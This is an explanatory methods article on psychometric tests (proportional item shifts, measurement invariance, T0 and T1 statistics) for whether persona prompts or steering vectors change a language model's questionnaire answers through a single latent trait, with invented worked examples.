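# Testing whether a manipulation changes questionnaire answers through one latent trait

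## What the test asks and the concepts it needs

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "Am the life of the party", that a respondent rates on a fixed scale, usually from 1 to 5. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models. Researchers can change a model's scores a great deal by telling it to answer as a certain sort of person or by altering its internal activations. An intervention that raises a model's extraversion score may have changed a trait, meaning one underlying variable that all the extraversion statements measure, or it may have changed the answers to those statements separately. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has methods for telling these possibilities apart.

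### A prompt raises an extraversion score

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, put a short self-description before each of a questionnaire's 300 statements. To make a model fairly extraverted, they ended the description with "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". They used opposite adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to create nine levels of extraversion. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5.

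The prompt works on nearly every statement, since an average of 4.90 leaves little room for low answers, but this doesn't show how it works. The researchers presented each statement separately with the description, so that no answer could depend on an earlier one, and took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability. The model may have represented the same outgoing person every time and based its answers on that, or it may have matched the words of the description against the words of the statement. For example, the second questionnaire in the same study includes "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and "talkative" is in the prompt, so word-matching would be enough to produce a high answer.

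The total score can't show whether a manipulation changes answers through one latent trait, because it averages over the differences between items that would show this. That is a reason to look at single answers, as Kao and Volkova did in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*. They prompted six models to be high or low on each of five traits, then checked for inconsistencies in single answers as well as for the right overall level.

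### The two manipulations

A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as a described person or with a described trait. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes nine common forms. Each combines a way of assigning the role ("You are a…", "Think of a…", or a mock interview) with a way of conveying who the person is, sometimes only through a name such as Ms. Garcia.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common method, in which researchers run the model on many pairs of contrasting prompts, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences. They then add a multiple of this vector at the same layer while the model answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) writes this as h ←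 h + αv, where h is the activation, v the vector and α the strength.

Steering also changes total scores. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an "outgoing" vector and found that extraversion scores rose in nearly a straight line as they raised α from −1 to 2. They had rewritten the questionnaire as scenarios, and a second model rated the answers. The straight line shows strong control over the score, but it doesn't show whether one trait changed, because the average would also rise in a straight line if each answer rose along its own.

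### The one-factor equation

Psychometricians call each statement an item. A scale is a set of items meant to measure the same thing. The extraversion scale of the Mini-IPIP6, a short questionnaire from the IPIP (a public pool of personality items), has four items. Two of them are "Am the life of the party" and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". The other two, "Don't talk a lot" and "Keep in the background", are reverse-keyed, which means that agreement indicates less extraversion. The scorer flips the answers to these two items before averaging. If answers run from 1 to 5, the scorer does this by subtracting each one from 6.

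Reverse-keyed items guard against respondents who agree with everything, but they can also make a meaningless total look sensible. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a respondent that gives the same answer to every item scores near the middle of the scale once the reverse-keyed answers are flipped. Human averages are also near the middle (between 2.89 and 3.66 across five traits in one reference sample), so a model that ignores the items' content can look typically human.

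The usual model of how a trait produces answers is a linear equation, one for each item i:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the answer to item i, and η (eta) is the latent trait, an unobserved variable that, by assumption, causes the answers to all items of the scale. The loading λᵢ is how much the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept τᵢ is the expected answer when the trait is at zero. The residual εᵢ covers everything else that affects this one answer, such as a quirk of wording or chance; it averages zero and is unrelated to the trait. In the standard version, the residuals of different items are also unrelated to one another, so η is the only reason answers to different items correlate. A reverse-keyed item has a negative loading before the scorer reverses its scores and a positive one afterwards.

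The trait has no natural unit, so researchers choose one, for example by setting its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in the control condition. They also need respondents who differ in η to estimate a loading. People already differ, but for a language model researchers have to create the differences, typically with background personas. Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 short descriptions with lines like "I like to remodel homes".

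Researchers disagree about whether η in a language model corresponds to anything like human extraversion. Sühr and colleagues think it is a mistake to read it that way, because psychologists calibrated these questionnaires on people and define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave. The test only requires a single variable that accounts for how the model's answers vary together, whatever that variable should be called.

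### Three ways for a manipulation to reach the answers

A path diagram represents variables as nodes and causal effects as arrows. In the diagram for this test, an arrow runs from the trait to each of the four items. The manipulation is another node, and its arrows can go in three places.

In the trait-only diagram, a single arrow runs from the manipulation to the trait, η. The prompt raises η, and the answers change because η causes them. In the items-only diagram, arrows run from the manipulation directly to some or all of the items, and the trait doesn't change. The trait-and-items diagram has both kinds of arrow.

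The trait effect is the part of the manipulation's effect that passes through η, and an item-specific effect is an effect on an item that bypasses η. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, apply the same distinction to trials of school programmes. They use the older psychometric terms "impact" for the trait effect and "differential item functioning" (DIF) for item-specific effects.

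The trait-only diagram, in which the manipulation's only arrow goes to the trait, makes the strongest claim. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* that a missing arrow means an effect of exactly zero, while an arrow leaves the size of the effect open. With four items, the trait-only diagram therefore requires the manipulation's direct effect on each of the four to be exactly zero.

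The three diagrams can produce the same score. In this invented example, the loadings are 0.6 for the items about being the life of the party and keeping in the background, and 0.9 for the two items about talking. The table gives mean answers after flipping.

| Item | Loading | Control | Trait only | Items only | Trait and items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Am the life of the party | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
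| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Don't talk a lot (flipped) | 0.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Keep in the background (flipped) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Scale score (mean) | | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

In the trait-only column, the prompt has raised η by one unit, so each item has shifted by its own loading. The check for proportional shifts relies on this pattern. In the items-only column, the prompt has only added 1.5 points to each item about talking, as might happen if the model merely responded to the word "talkative". A paper that reports only the scale score would give the same result for both.

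The last column comes from a trait effect of half a unit plus 0.75 points on each item about talking. A full-unit rise in η would produce exactly the same column if it came with an increase of 0.3 points on each item about talking and a decrease of 0.3 points on each of the other two. A researcher can't tell these accounts apart from item means alone. Separating the trait effect from the item-specific effects requires assuming that certain items, called anchor items, have no item-specific effect. Choosing the wrong anchor items gives a wrong answer about the trait.

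### Measurement invariance

The formal version of "the manipulation acts only through the trait" is measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the standard definition and credits it to a 1989 paper by the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh. The answers x are measurement invariant with respect to a variable v if

F(x | η, v) = F(x | η)

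for all values of x, η and v, where F is the distribution of the answers. In the present case v is the condition, manipulated or control. Meredith proves that the definition amounts to conditional independence: for anyone who already knows a respondent's trait level, learning the condition doesn't help to predict the answers.

Suppose two simulated respondents both have η = 1. One is in the control condition and has an outgoing background persona. The other started at 0, and a persona prompt raised it to 1. Measurement invariance requires that both have the same chance of giving each possible answer to each item. A prompt therefore violates invariance if it makes the answers to an item far more uniform, even if their average stays at the value expected from the trait level.

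Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, distinguish two kinds of group difference on an intelligence test item. If men do better because they are on average more intelligent, the difference is called impact. If men do better than women of equal intelligence, the item is biased. A biased item need not measure a second, unwanted trait. Their example is a questionnaire that measures height and includes the item "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman of 5.8 feet may agree because she thinks of a women's team, while a man of the same height disagrees because he thinks of a men's team. The item violates invariance although it measures only height, because respondents judge themselves against their own group. Similarly, a model prompted to answer as a librarian might rate its talkativeness relative to other librarians. A violation therefore shows that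 the manipulation doesn't act only through the trait, but finding the reason requires separate investigation.

Much of the debate about questionnaires and language models concerns invariance between people and models, which Sühr and colleagues ask for. This test concerns invariance between two conditions of the same model. A model's loadings might differ from human loadings and still be the same with and without the prompt.

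### Why a well-fitting factor model is not enough

Researchers often defend a score by showing that the one-factor equation fits, meaning that the items vary together as they would if they all reflected a single variable. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, show why this is not enough. They call the equation the *basic* factor model, which describes only how the items vary together. The model is *structural* if, in addition, every cause of the answers acts on them through the trait, and the answers themselves have no effects on anything else. A researcher who compares average scores between a treated group and a control group and attributes the difference to the trait is relying on the structural model, usually with evidence only for the basic one.

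The items-only column of the table shows the gap. Suppose that the control answers follow the one-factor equation perfectly, and that the prompt adds 1.5 points to every simulated respondent's answers to the two items about talking. Adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its covariance with any other variable, so the equation fits just as well in the manipulated condition, with the same loadings. Only the intercepts of those two items change. Checking fit within each condition therefore can't show that the trait didn't change, which is why tests of measurement invariance also compare intercepts across conditions.

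VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also give a real-data example in which the other variable is an outcome rather than a treatment. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five items and a very good psychometric record. In a study of about 13,000 people, higher satisfaction on four of the items was associated with a lower risk of dying over the next four years, with risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The remaining item, which asks whether respondents would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over, had a ratio of 0.98, practically no association. Their formal test rejected the structural model for this scale. The rejection doesn't make it a bad scale or establish which other causal structure is right. There might be several latent variables, or none.

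### What carries over to new items

Whether a manipulation acts through the trait matters for predicting answers to new items. Halpin and Gilbert point out that a trait effect, by definition, generalises to other measures of the same trait, while item-specific effects depend on which items are in the test. Suppose someone adds a fifth extraversion item, about enjoying crowds, with a loading of 0.7. If the trait-only column is right and the new item has no item-specific effect, its mean answer will rise by 0.7. If the items-only column is right, we have no reason to expect a rise, since the item doesn't mention talking.

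This problem has occurred on a large scale in education research. Halpin and Gilbert cite two meta-analyses in which school programmes in mathematics and science appeared 0.30 and 0.27 standard deviations more effective when the researchers had written the outcome test. One suggested explanation is that such tests contain material that only the treated pupils have seen. Halpin and Gilbert re-analysed 34 datasets from 22 randomised trials and found that, after they allowed for item-specific effects, the estimated treatment effects depended substantially less on who had written the test.

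Persona experiments can easily have the same problem. Serapio-García and colleagues took most of their adjectives from an established list, matched them to the 30 narrower traits that their main questionnaire covers, and had a psychometrician write more to fill gaps. This design is sensible for controlling a model's scores, but it also means that the prompt and the questionnaire share much of their content, so one would expect a large rise in the total score whether or not a common trait changed.

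## Checking whether item shifts are proportional to loadings

If a manipulation changes the answers only by changing the trait, an item twice as sensitive to the trait should shift twice as far. A researcher can check this from the item means and loadings without observing the trait.

### Deriving the prediction

Take the one-factor equation, xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ, and suppose that the trait-only diagram is correct. The manipulation then leaves every intercept and loading as it was, and the residuals average zero in both conditions. The mean answers to item i are therefore

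control mean = τᵢ + λᵢ × (mean trait level in the control condition)

manipulated mean = τᵢ + λᵢ × (mean trait level in the manipulated condition)

Subtracting the control mean from the manipulated mean removes the intercept:

shiftᵢ = λᵢ × trait effect

The trait effect is the difference between the two mean trait levels, so it is one number for the whole scale. Dividing each item's shift by its loading must then give that same number every time:

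shiftᵢ / λᵢ = trait effect, for every item i

The trait's unit doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies all the loadings by the same factor and leaves the ratios equal to one another.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove this as Theorem 1 of their 2022 paper. They write it as λᵢ × shiftⱼ = λⱼ × shiftᵢ for every pair of items, which avoids dividing by a loading of zero. The theorem requires that the linear equation holds and that the manipulation affects answers only through the trait. The residuals of different items may correlate, and random assignment isn't necessary.

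The prediction concerns only means, so it is weaker than measurement invariance. A prompt that violated invariance only by making answers more uniform would still produce proportional shifts.

The basic idea is older than the theorem. In *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, Fu and Green (2025) trace their approach to work from the 1970s by Costner and by Alwin and Tessler. They use the formula in reverse, to estimate loadings from shifts. If item 1 has a loading of 1 by convention, then the shift of item j divided by the shift of item 1 estimates item j's loading. The covariances among the items give a second estimate, which doesn't use the treatment. If the two estimates differ by more than chance allows, at least one assumption of the model is wrong.

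### Three manipulations with the same total

Six invented items have loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6, and the last is reverse-keyed. Three manipulations, A, B and C, shift the mean raw answers as follows. Each ratio is the shift divided by the loading.

| Item | Loading | Shift A | Ratio A | Shift B | Ratio B | Shift C | Ratio C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 2.38 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
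| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 2.38 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| 6 (reverse-keyed) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Total after reverse scoring | | 3.8 | | 3.8 | | 3.8 | |
| Share of squared shifts that the loadings account for | | 100% | | 51% | | 84% | |

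Once reverse scoring has changed the sign of item 6's shift, all three totals are 3.8, but the ratios are very different. Manipulation A raised the trait by one unit and did nothing else. Manipulation B changed two items and left the other four alone. Manipulation C raised the trait by 0.6 and also added 0.38 to every raw answer, as a general tendency to agree would. In item 6 the two effects nearly cancel (−0.36 + 0.38 = 0.02), so this item shows most clearly that C did more than raise the trait.

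The shares in the bottom row come from a regression of the shifts on the loadings, with a line that has to pass through the origin because an item with no loading shouldn't shift. The share is

(Σ λᵢ shiftᵢ)² / (Σ λᵢ² × Σ shiftᵢ²)

The share of the squared shifts that the loadings account for is a bad summary. In case B, it is half, even though four of the six items haven't moved. In case C, it is 84%, which many readers would take as good support for a single trait. The slope of the line, which should estimate the trait effect, is 0.99 in case C, although the true effect is 0.6.

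The share of the squared shifts that the loadings account for is high by default because the comparison is with no shift at all. If a manipulation moved all six items by the same amount after reverse scoring, the loadings would still account for 96% of the squared shifts, because most loadings on a decent scale are of similar size. A scale whose loadings are nearly equal can't distinguish a trait effect from this kind of uniform shift, so a useful test of proportionality needs items with clearly different loadings.

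The ratio of shift to loading is less reliable for items with low loadings. An error of 0.1 in a shift changes the ratio by 0.125 when the loading is 0.8 and by 0.25 when it is 0.4, so the ratios for weak items vary widely even when the true shifts are proportional to the loadings. The formal tests therefore check whether the shifts depart from proportionality by more than their sampling error.

Even the perfect pattern in case A doesn't prove that the manipulation acted through one latent trait. Six separate effects could happen to be proportional to the loadings, and with a language model this wouldn't be much of a coincidence. Items about talking may well have high loadings on extraversion, so a model that merely matched the word "talkative" would change its answers most on the high-loading items.

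### What unequal ratios say about single items

As in the earlier four-item example, item means alone can't show that items 1 and 2 are the faulty ones in case B. The trait might have risen by 2.375 units while item-specific effects on the other four items cancelled the rise exactly.

*A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2015) makes the general argument for tests with right and wrong answers. In the Rasch model, a standard model for such tests, the data determine only how difficult items are relative to each other. We can therefore test whether the relative difficulty of two items differs between groups, but not whether a single item is harder for one group. Bechger and Maris test pairs of items for this reason. They also sketch an extension to items that differ in how sharply they distinguish high from low ability, where only ratios between items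 are testable. They anticipate the pairwise logic of Theorem 1 but don't state the formula with loadings.

In their example with real data, they applied three standard methods to six items answered by 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers. All three flagged the same four items as working differently for trainees with different prior schooling. When they removed two of the flagged items and repeated the analysis, the other two were no longer flagged, but an item that had previously passed was.

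In case B, four items agree with one another and two don't. Concluding that the two are the exceptions requires an additional assumption, that such items are a minority. Bechger and Maris call this assumption an opinion, which no data can confirm or refute. It may be reasonable when four items haven't moved at all, since exact cancellation in all four would be strange, but making it amounts to choosing the four as anchor items.

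### T0, the test with estimated loadings

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt turn the theorem into two tests. The first, T0, compares the observed item means with the closest set of means that obeys proportionality. For d items and p conditions, the hypothesis is that the mean of item i in condition z equals

γᵢ + (λᵢ / λ₁) × β_z

where γᵢ is the item's mean in the control condition and β_z is the shift of item 1 in condition z. The shifts of all the other items then follow from their loadings. A computer searches for the values of γ and β that bring the predicted means as close as possible to the observed ones, giving less weight to means that the data determine less precisely. T0 is the remaining discrepancy, multiplied by the number of respondents. If the hypothesis is true and the sample is large, T0 follows a chi-squared distribution.

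The degrees of freedom are the number of means minus the number of free parameters. There are d × p means, d values of γ and p − 1 values of β, which leaves (d − 1)(p − 1). With six items and two conditions this is 5, and we reject proportionality at the 5% level if T0 is above 11.1.

The loadings come from the covariances between items. If the trait has a variance of 1 and the residuals are uncorrelated, the covariance of items i and j is λᵢλⱼ, and three items are enough to solve for the loadings. The test also allows for uncertainty in the estimated loadings.

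T0 can reject a true hypothesis if the items' residuals are correlated. Suppose three items all have a loading of 0.6, so that each pair should have a covariance of 0.36, but two of them are near-paraphrases, and their shared wording adds 0.18 to their covariance. Solving for the loadings gives 0.73 for each of the paraphrases and 0.49 for the third item. A manipulation that only raises the trait by one unit shifts every item by 0.6. The ratios of shift to estimated loading are then 0.82, 0.82 and 1.22, and with enough respondents T0 will reject the hypothesis even though the manipulation changed only the trait. This could easily happen with personality scales, which contain many near-paraphrases.

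A second problem arises when the manipulation is strong, because VanderWeele and Vansteelandt compute the covariances over the whole sample. This does little harm when the groups differ slightly, but persona prompts can move items by several points. In case B, with half the respondents in each condition, the joint shift of items 1 and 2 adds ¼ × 1.9 × 1.9 = 0.90 to their covariance, which would be 0.64 from the trait alone. This biases the estimated loadings towards the shifts being tested. Estimating the loadings within the control condition avoids this bias.

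Fu and Green describe a similar test. They compare a model in which the treatment acts only on the latent outcome with one in which it has a separate effect on each measure. With three measures, the first model has 8 free parameters and the second has 10, so the comparison has 2 degrees of freedom, the same as T0 with three items and two conditions. If the single-trait model fits clearly worse, they recommend using the separate effects instead. Researchers can run this comparison in standard structural equation software, but the usual version assumes normally distributed data. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prefer their own test, partly because it makes weaker assumptions about distributions and partly because an overall test of fit may reject a model for reasons unrelated to whether the effect runs through the latent trait.

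### T1, the test without loadings

The second test, T1, doesn't use the loadings at all. It replaces λᵢ / λ₁ with a free number αᵢ for each item, so that the mean of item i in condition z is

γᵢ + αᵢ × β_z

With one manipulation and a control condition, this hypothesis can't be tested, because setting each αᵢ equal to the item's shift fits any data. It becomes testable with two or more manipulations, because it then requires all of them to produce the same profile of shifts across the items, differing only in size or sign. For d items and p conditions, the test has (d − 1)(p − 2) degrees of freedom, which is zero for two conditions and 5 for six items and three conditions.

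The test never estimates a loading, so related residuals no longer matter. The items can be near-paraphrases of each other, and two are enough.

However, T1 can pass even when a manipulation doesn't change the trait. Suppose we add a half-strength version of manipulation B, which raises items 1 and 2 by 0.95 each and leaves the others alone. The two profiles are proportional to each other, with α equal to 1 for items 1 and 2 and to 0 for the rest, so T1 passes. The same would happen with several strengths of one steering vector, or with prompts that say "a bit", "very" and "extremely" before the same adjectives, provided that the item-specific effects grow in proportion to the dose.

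Shifts that are proportional to the loadings always have the T1 pattern. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's Theorem 2 also states the converse, but its proof sets the loadings equal to the fitted αs, up to a common factor. If the covariances between the items have already fixed the loadings, the loadings may be quite different from the αs, as they are in case B, and shifts with the T1 pattern need not be proportional to them. Passing T1 is therefore weaker evidence than passing T0.

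The remedy is to use manipulations that differ in kind. Suppose a second prompt raises items 3 and 4 by 1.9 each and leaves the others unchanged. No single set of αs can fit both prompts, and T1 will reject. Two prompts that both contain the word "talkative" are too similar for this purpose. A list of adjectives, a biography that uses none of them, and a steering vector would make a much harder test, because item-specific effects from such different sources are unlikely to share a profile, while shifts produced through a common trait would have to share one. With at least three items, it makes sense to run T0 as well, since it can fail on the loadings when T1 passes.

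### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried both tests on the five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which one item, about changing almost nothing if one could live again, had practically no association with mortality. For T0 they compared people who died within four years with people who survived. The theorem applies to outcomes as well as treatments, so if only the trait connects the answers with death, the differences in item means between the two groups must be proportional to the loadings. This holds even with confounding, as long as the confounder affects the answers only through the trait. For example, illness may lower life satisfaction and also cause death, but under that condition the differences it produces will still be proportional to the loadings.

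With 12,135 people, T0 was 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom. If the hypothesis were true, the probability of a value at least that large would be about 1 in 100 billion. T1 needs at least three groups, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt split both the survivors and the dead by whether they had exercised at least once a week some years earlier. With 10,362 people in these four groups, T1 was 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom.

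The T1 result answers the objection that related residuals had distorted the loadings in T0. But it doesn't isolate mortality, because the four groups also differ in exercise, which may account for some or all of the rejection. This doesn't affect the general claim, since under the structural model the answers should be proportionally related to exercise as well.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt conclude that the scale doesn't measure a single life-satisfaction variable through which all five items relate to the rest of the world. They don't conclude that researchers should remove the item about living life over, because they think no test can settle the conceptual question of whether freedom from regret belongs to life satisfaction. Without that item, the other four might pass the test for mortality but still fail it for another outcome or treatment. Even if all five items had passed, it would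 take passes across many treatments and outcomes to give some reason to think that the structural model is approximately right. Until then, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt recommend analysing the items one at a time.

The amount by which a chi-squared statistic of this type exceeds its degrees of freedom grows, on average, in proportion to the number of respondents. With a tenth of the people and the same pattern of means, T0 would have averaged about 9, just short of the 5% threshold of 9.5. Someone testing a language model can easily create thousands of simulated respondents, and will then reject proportionality over departures too small to care about. With only 100 respondents, a pass may mean very little. Anyone who reports T0 should also report the individual shifts and their standard errors, so that readers can see how large the departures are.

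### Floors, ceilings and curved items

A manipulation that acts only through the trait can still fail the test if the answers aren't a linear function of the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, an item with a control mean of 4.4 can rise by at most 0.6. If its loading is 0.8 and the trait rises by one unit, its ratio of shift to loading can't exceed 0.75, while an item that starts at 3 has room for its full shift.

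With strong persona prompts, the ceiling of the response scale may determine the whole result. Suppose a prompt pushes every answer to 5. Each item's shift is then 5 minus its control mean, regardless of its loading. In the four-item example of the previous section, with control means of 2.6, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.2 and loadings of 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the shifts would be 2.4, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.8, and the ratios of shift to loading would be 4.0, 2.2, 2.0 and 3.0. Proportionality fails badly, but we can't infer from this whether a trait changed. The most extreme extraversion prompt of Serapio-García and colleagues must come close to this case. Milder prompts are much better suited to the test.

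Floors and ceilings also distort the loadings. In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele simulated 1,000 respondents answering six items that measured one trait, each with a loading of 0.9. He then gave three items a floor just below the average and the other three a ceiling just above it, so the first three distinguished mainly among people high on the trait and the other three mainly among people low on it. A one-factor model failed (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁰⁶), while a two-factor model fitted well (p = 0.88). He suggests that this may be why a well-known optimism questionnaire, with three positively and three negatively worded items, seems to measure optimism and pessimism as separate traits.

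If a manipulation raised the trait by one unit in the same set-up, the three items with a floor would shift by about 0.62 and the three with a ceiling by about 0.31. The two sets mirror each other in the control condition, so their control loadings would not predict this difference. A researcher who saw one set shift twice as much as the other might well infer item-specific effects, even though a single trait produced all the answers.

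The simplest way to deal with this problem is to look at the distribution of answers to each item in each condition and weaken the manipulation until few answers are at the ends of the scale. Another is to use a model that includes the limits of the scale. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024), which examines how antidepressants affect the separate items of depression scales, fits a logistic model with explicit thresholds between answer options. In such a model, a smaller rise in the answers to an item that starts near the top of the scale doesn't necessarily imply an item-specific effect. The model also estimates how much the item-specific effects vary around the average effect.

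Fu and Green prefer to change the measurements by adding up several coarse items to form a finer index. In their simulations with 5 to 20 yes-or-no items, the relation between the index and the trait becomes straighter as the number of items grows. This works well for estimating a trait effect, but it can remove the evidence needed to test whether there is one. If we add items 1, 3 and 5 in case B into one index, and items 2, 4 and the reverse-scored item 6 into another, the indices have loadings of 1.8 and 2.0. Both shift by 1.9, so the ratios of shift to loading are 1.06 and 0.95. The shifts now look almost exactly proportional to the loadings, even though the manipulation affects only two of the six items.

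A newer proposal keeps the items apart and lets each of them have its own curve. Fu and Green (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes*, choose one item as a benchmark and look for a "bridge function" for each of the others. The bridge function hⱼ converts answers to item j into the units of the benchmark, item 1, so that at every trait level the average converted answer equals the average benchmark answer:

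E[hⱼ(xⱼ) | η] = E[x₁ | η]

For linear items, the conversion multiplies by λ₁/λⱼ and adds a constant, so comparing converted shifts is the same as comparing shifts divided by loadings. For curved items, the conversion is nonlinear. If the manipulation acts only through the trait, all converted items should shift by the same amount as the benchmark.

The trait η is unobserved, so Fu and Green estimate the functions with instrumental variables, which are related to the trait but not to the errors in the items concerned. They show that the other items, background characteristics and the treatment itself can all serve as instruments. They can legitimately use the treatment because they want to estimate a trait effect. Someone testing whether the effect runs only through the trait has to leave the treatment out, because it is a valid instrument only if it has no item-specific effects, which is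 what the test is meant to check. The functions should be estimated from the control condition, with the other items and the background personas as instruments.

This solution requires control respondents who cover the trait levels that the manipulation produces. Otherwise, the curve is guesswork at those levels. If every answer to an item is 5, no function can recover information from those answers. With five answer options, a bridge function has only five values to adjust, so an exact match may not exist. I have not seen this solution applied to a language model's questionnaire answers, and for now a moderate manipulation that keeps answers near the middle of the scale looks safer.

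### Why correlating shifts with loadings misleads

Correlating the shifts with the loadings across items is a quick but unreliable way to test for a common trait. Intelligence researchers have used this procedure for decades under the name "method of correlated vectors", taking a high correlation as evidence for a common trait. Arthur Jensen developed it to test the hypothesis that differences between ethnic groups on cognitive tests are due to general intelligence, and others later applied it to single test items. *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (Wicherts, 2017) shows that, when the method is applied to single items, the correlation can be high even if the differences don't come from a common trait, and low even if they do.

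The correlation between item shifts and loadings can be low even when one common trait explains all the shifts. Wicherts calculated it for 60 ideal items that measured one trait without bias, in pairs of groups that differed only in their mean or spread on that trait. It should always have been close to 1, but it ranged from .05 to .97, depending on where the groups stood on the trait and which group supplied the loadings. In this literature the loadings are usually correlations between an item and the total score, and these change with the group. If nearly everyone in a group gets an item right, scores on that item hardly vary, so its correlation with the total is low. In one five-item example, the item-total correlations of a low-scoring group correlated at −.72 with those of a high-scoring group, although the items worked identically in both.

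It can also find a common trait where there is none. Wicherts took six groups who had completed Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of 60 reasoning puzzles, and compared them with students who had answered 60 items about anxiety and anger or 60 personality items. He arranged these items so that their shares of positive answers followed a similar order to the puzzles' shares of correct answers. The comparison makes no sense, because the two groups in each pair took entirely different tests. Still, the average correlations were .23 and .29, close to the average of .30 that proponents had reported for 11 real studies of the puzzles.

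An item's correlation with the total and the possible difference between two groups on that item both depend on how many people answer positively. Both are largest when about half do and shrink near 0% and 100%, so they tend to correlate positively across items, whatever the items measure. Five-point answers have the same problem near the ends of the scale. If some personality items average close to 5 in the control condition, they will tend to have low loadings and small shifts, and the correlation between loadings and shifts will look like support for a common trait.

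Defenders of the method have pointed to statistical corrections that combine many studies and adjust for sampling error and unreliable measurement. Wicherts, in *This (method) is (not) fine*, replies that such corrections are futile. He seems right, because they adjust only for noise, and the correlations in his calculations varied even without noise.

Correlating shifts with loadings is unreliable even when the items are perfectly linear. In the six-item example, the correlation between raw shifts and raw loadings is .54 for manipulation B and exactly 1 for manipulation C. After reverse scoring item 6, which only changes the direction of one scale, it is .86 for B and .37 for C. Which manipulation has the higher correlation therefore depends on a scoring convention, while the ratios of shift to loading stay the same. The correlation for C can be perfect because adding a constant to all the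 shifts doesn't change a correlation. The raw shifts in C lie exactly on a straight line, but the line crosses the vertical axis at 0.38 instead of zero, and that 0.38 is the part of the effect unrelated to the trait.

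## Designing the experiment when the respondent is a language model

The loadings in a proportionality test have to come from respondents who differ on the trait. In a study of people, each participant is one respondent. With a language model, the researcher has to decide what counts as a respondent, and this decision determines whether the loadings exist and what they mean.

### Models, personas or repeated samples

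A language model might be like a population, with each completed questionnaire coming from a new member, or like one individual, and nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) calls this the measurement unit problem. To obtain multiple respondents, researchers have used repeated samples from one prompt, background personas given to one model, or many different models.

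Repeated samples are the easiest option, but they are useless for estimating loadings if each item goes into a separate call. With a fixed prompt, the model has a fixed probability of giving each answer to each item, and each call draws its answer independently. The pairing of answers into rows is therefore arbitrary, and shuffling any column would give an equally correct data file. The items covary only by chance.

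In the one-factor equation, the covariance of items 1 and 2 is λ₁λ₂ × Var(η). Here it is zero because the same prompt puts the model at the same trait level every time, so Var(η) is zero. The covariance would be zero whatever the loadings were, so more samples wouldn't help estimate them, and the lack of covariance is no evidence against a latent trait.

Raising the sampling temperature makes less likely answers more frequent, but this only adds noise to each item separately. Mixing several temperatures does create covariance between items, because higher temperatures tend to pull average answers towards the middle of the scale. Items with high averages fall together, while items with low averages rise. A factor analysis of such data may therefore produce a factor that reflects temperature rather than a trait.

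Using many models as respondents gives real variance, but the factor then describes how models differ. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. It was related partly to how readily a model endorses statements about inner experience, such as bodily sensations, and partly to how socially desirable the statements are. A persona prompt given to one model won't necessarily change its answers along the same dimension.

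*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) treats each model as an individual and omits factor analysis because it is unclear how to construct a proper sample. This is consistent, but it leaves no loadings to compare with the shifts in answers.

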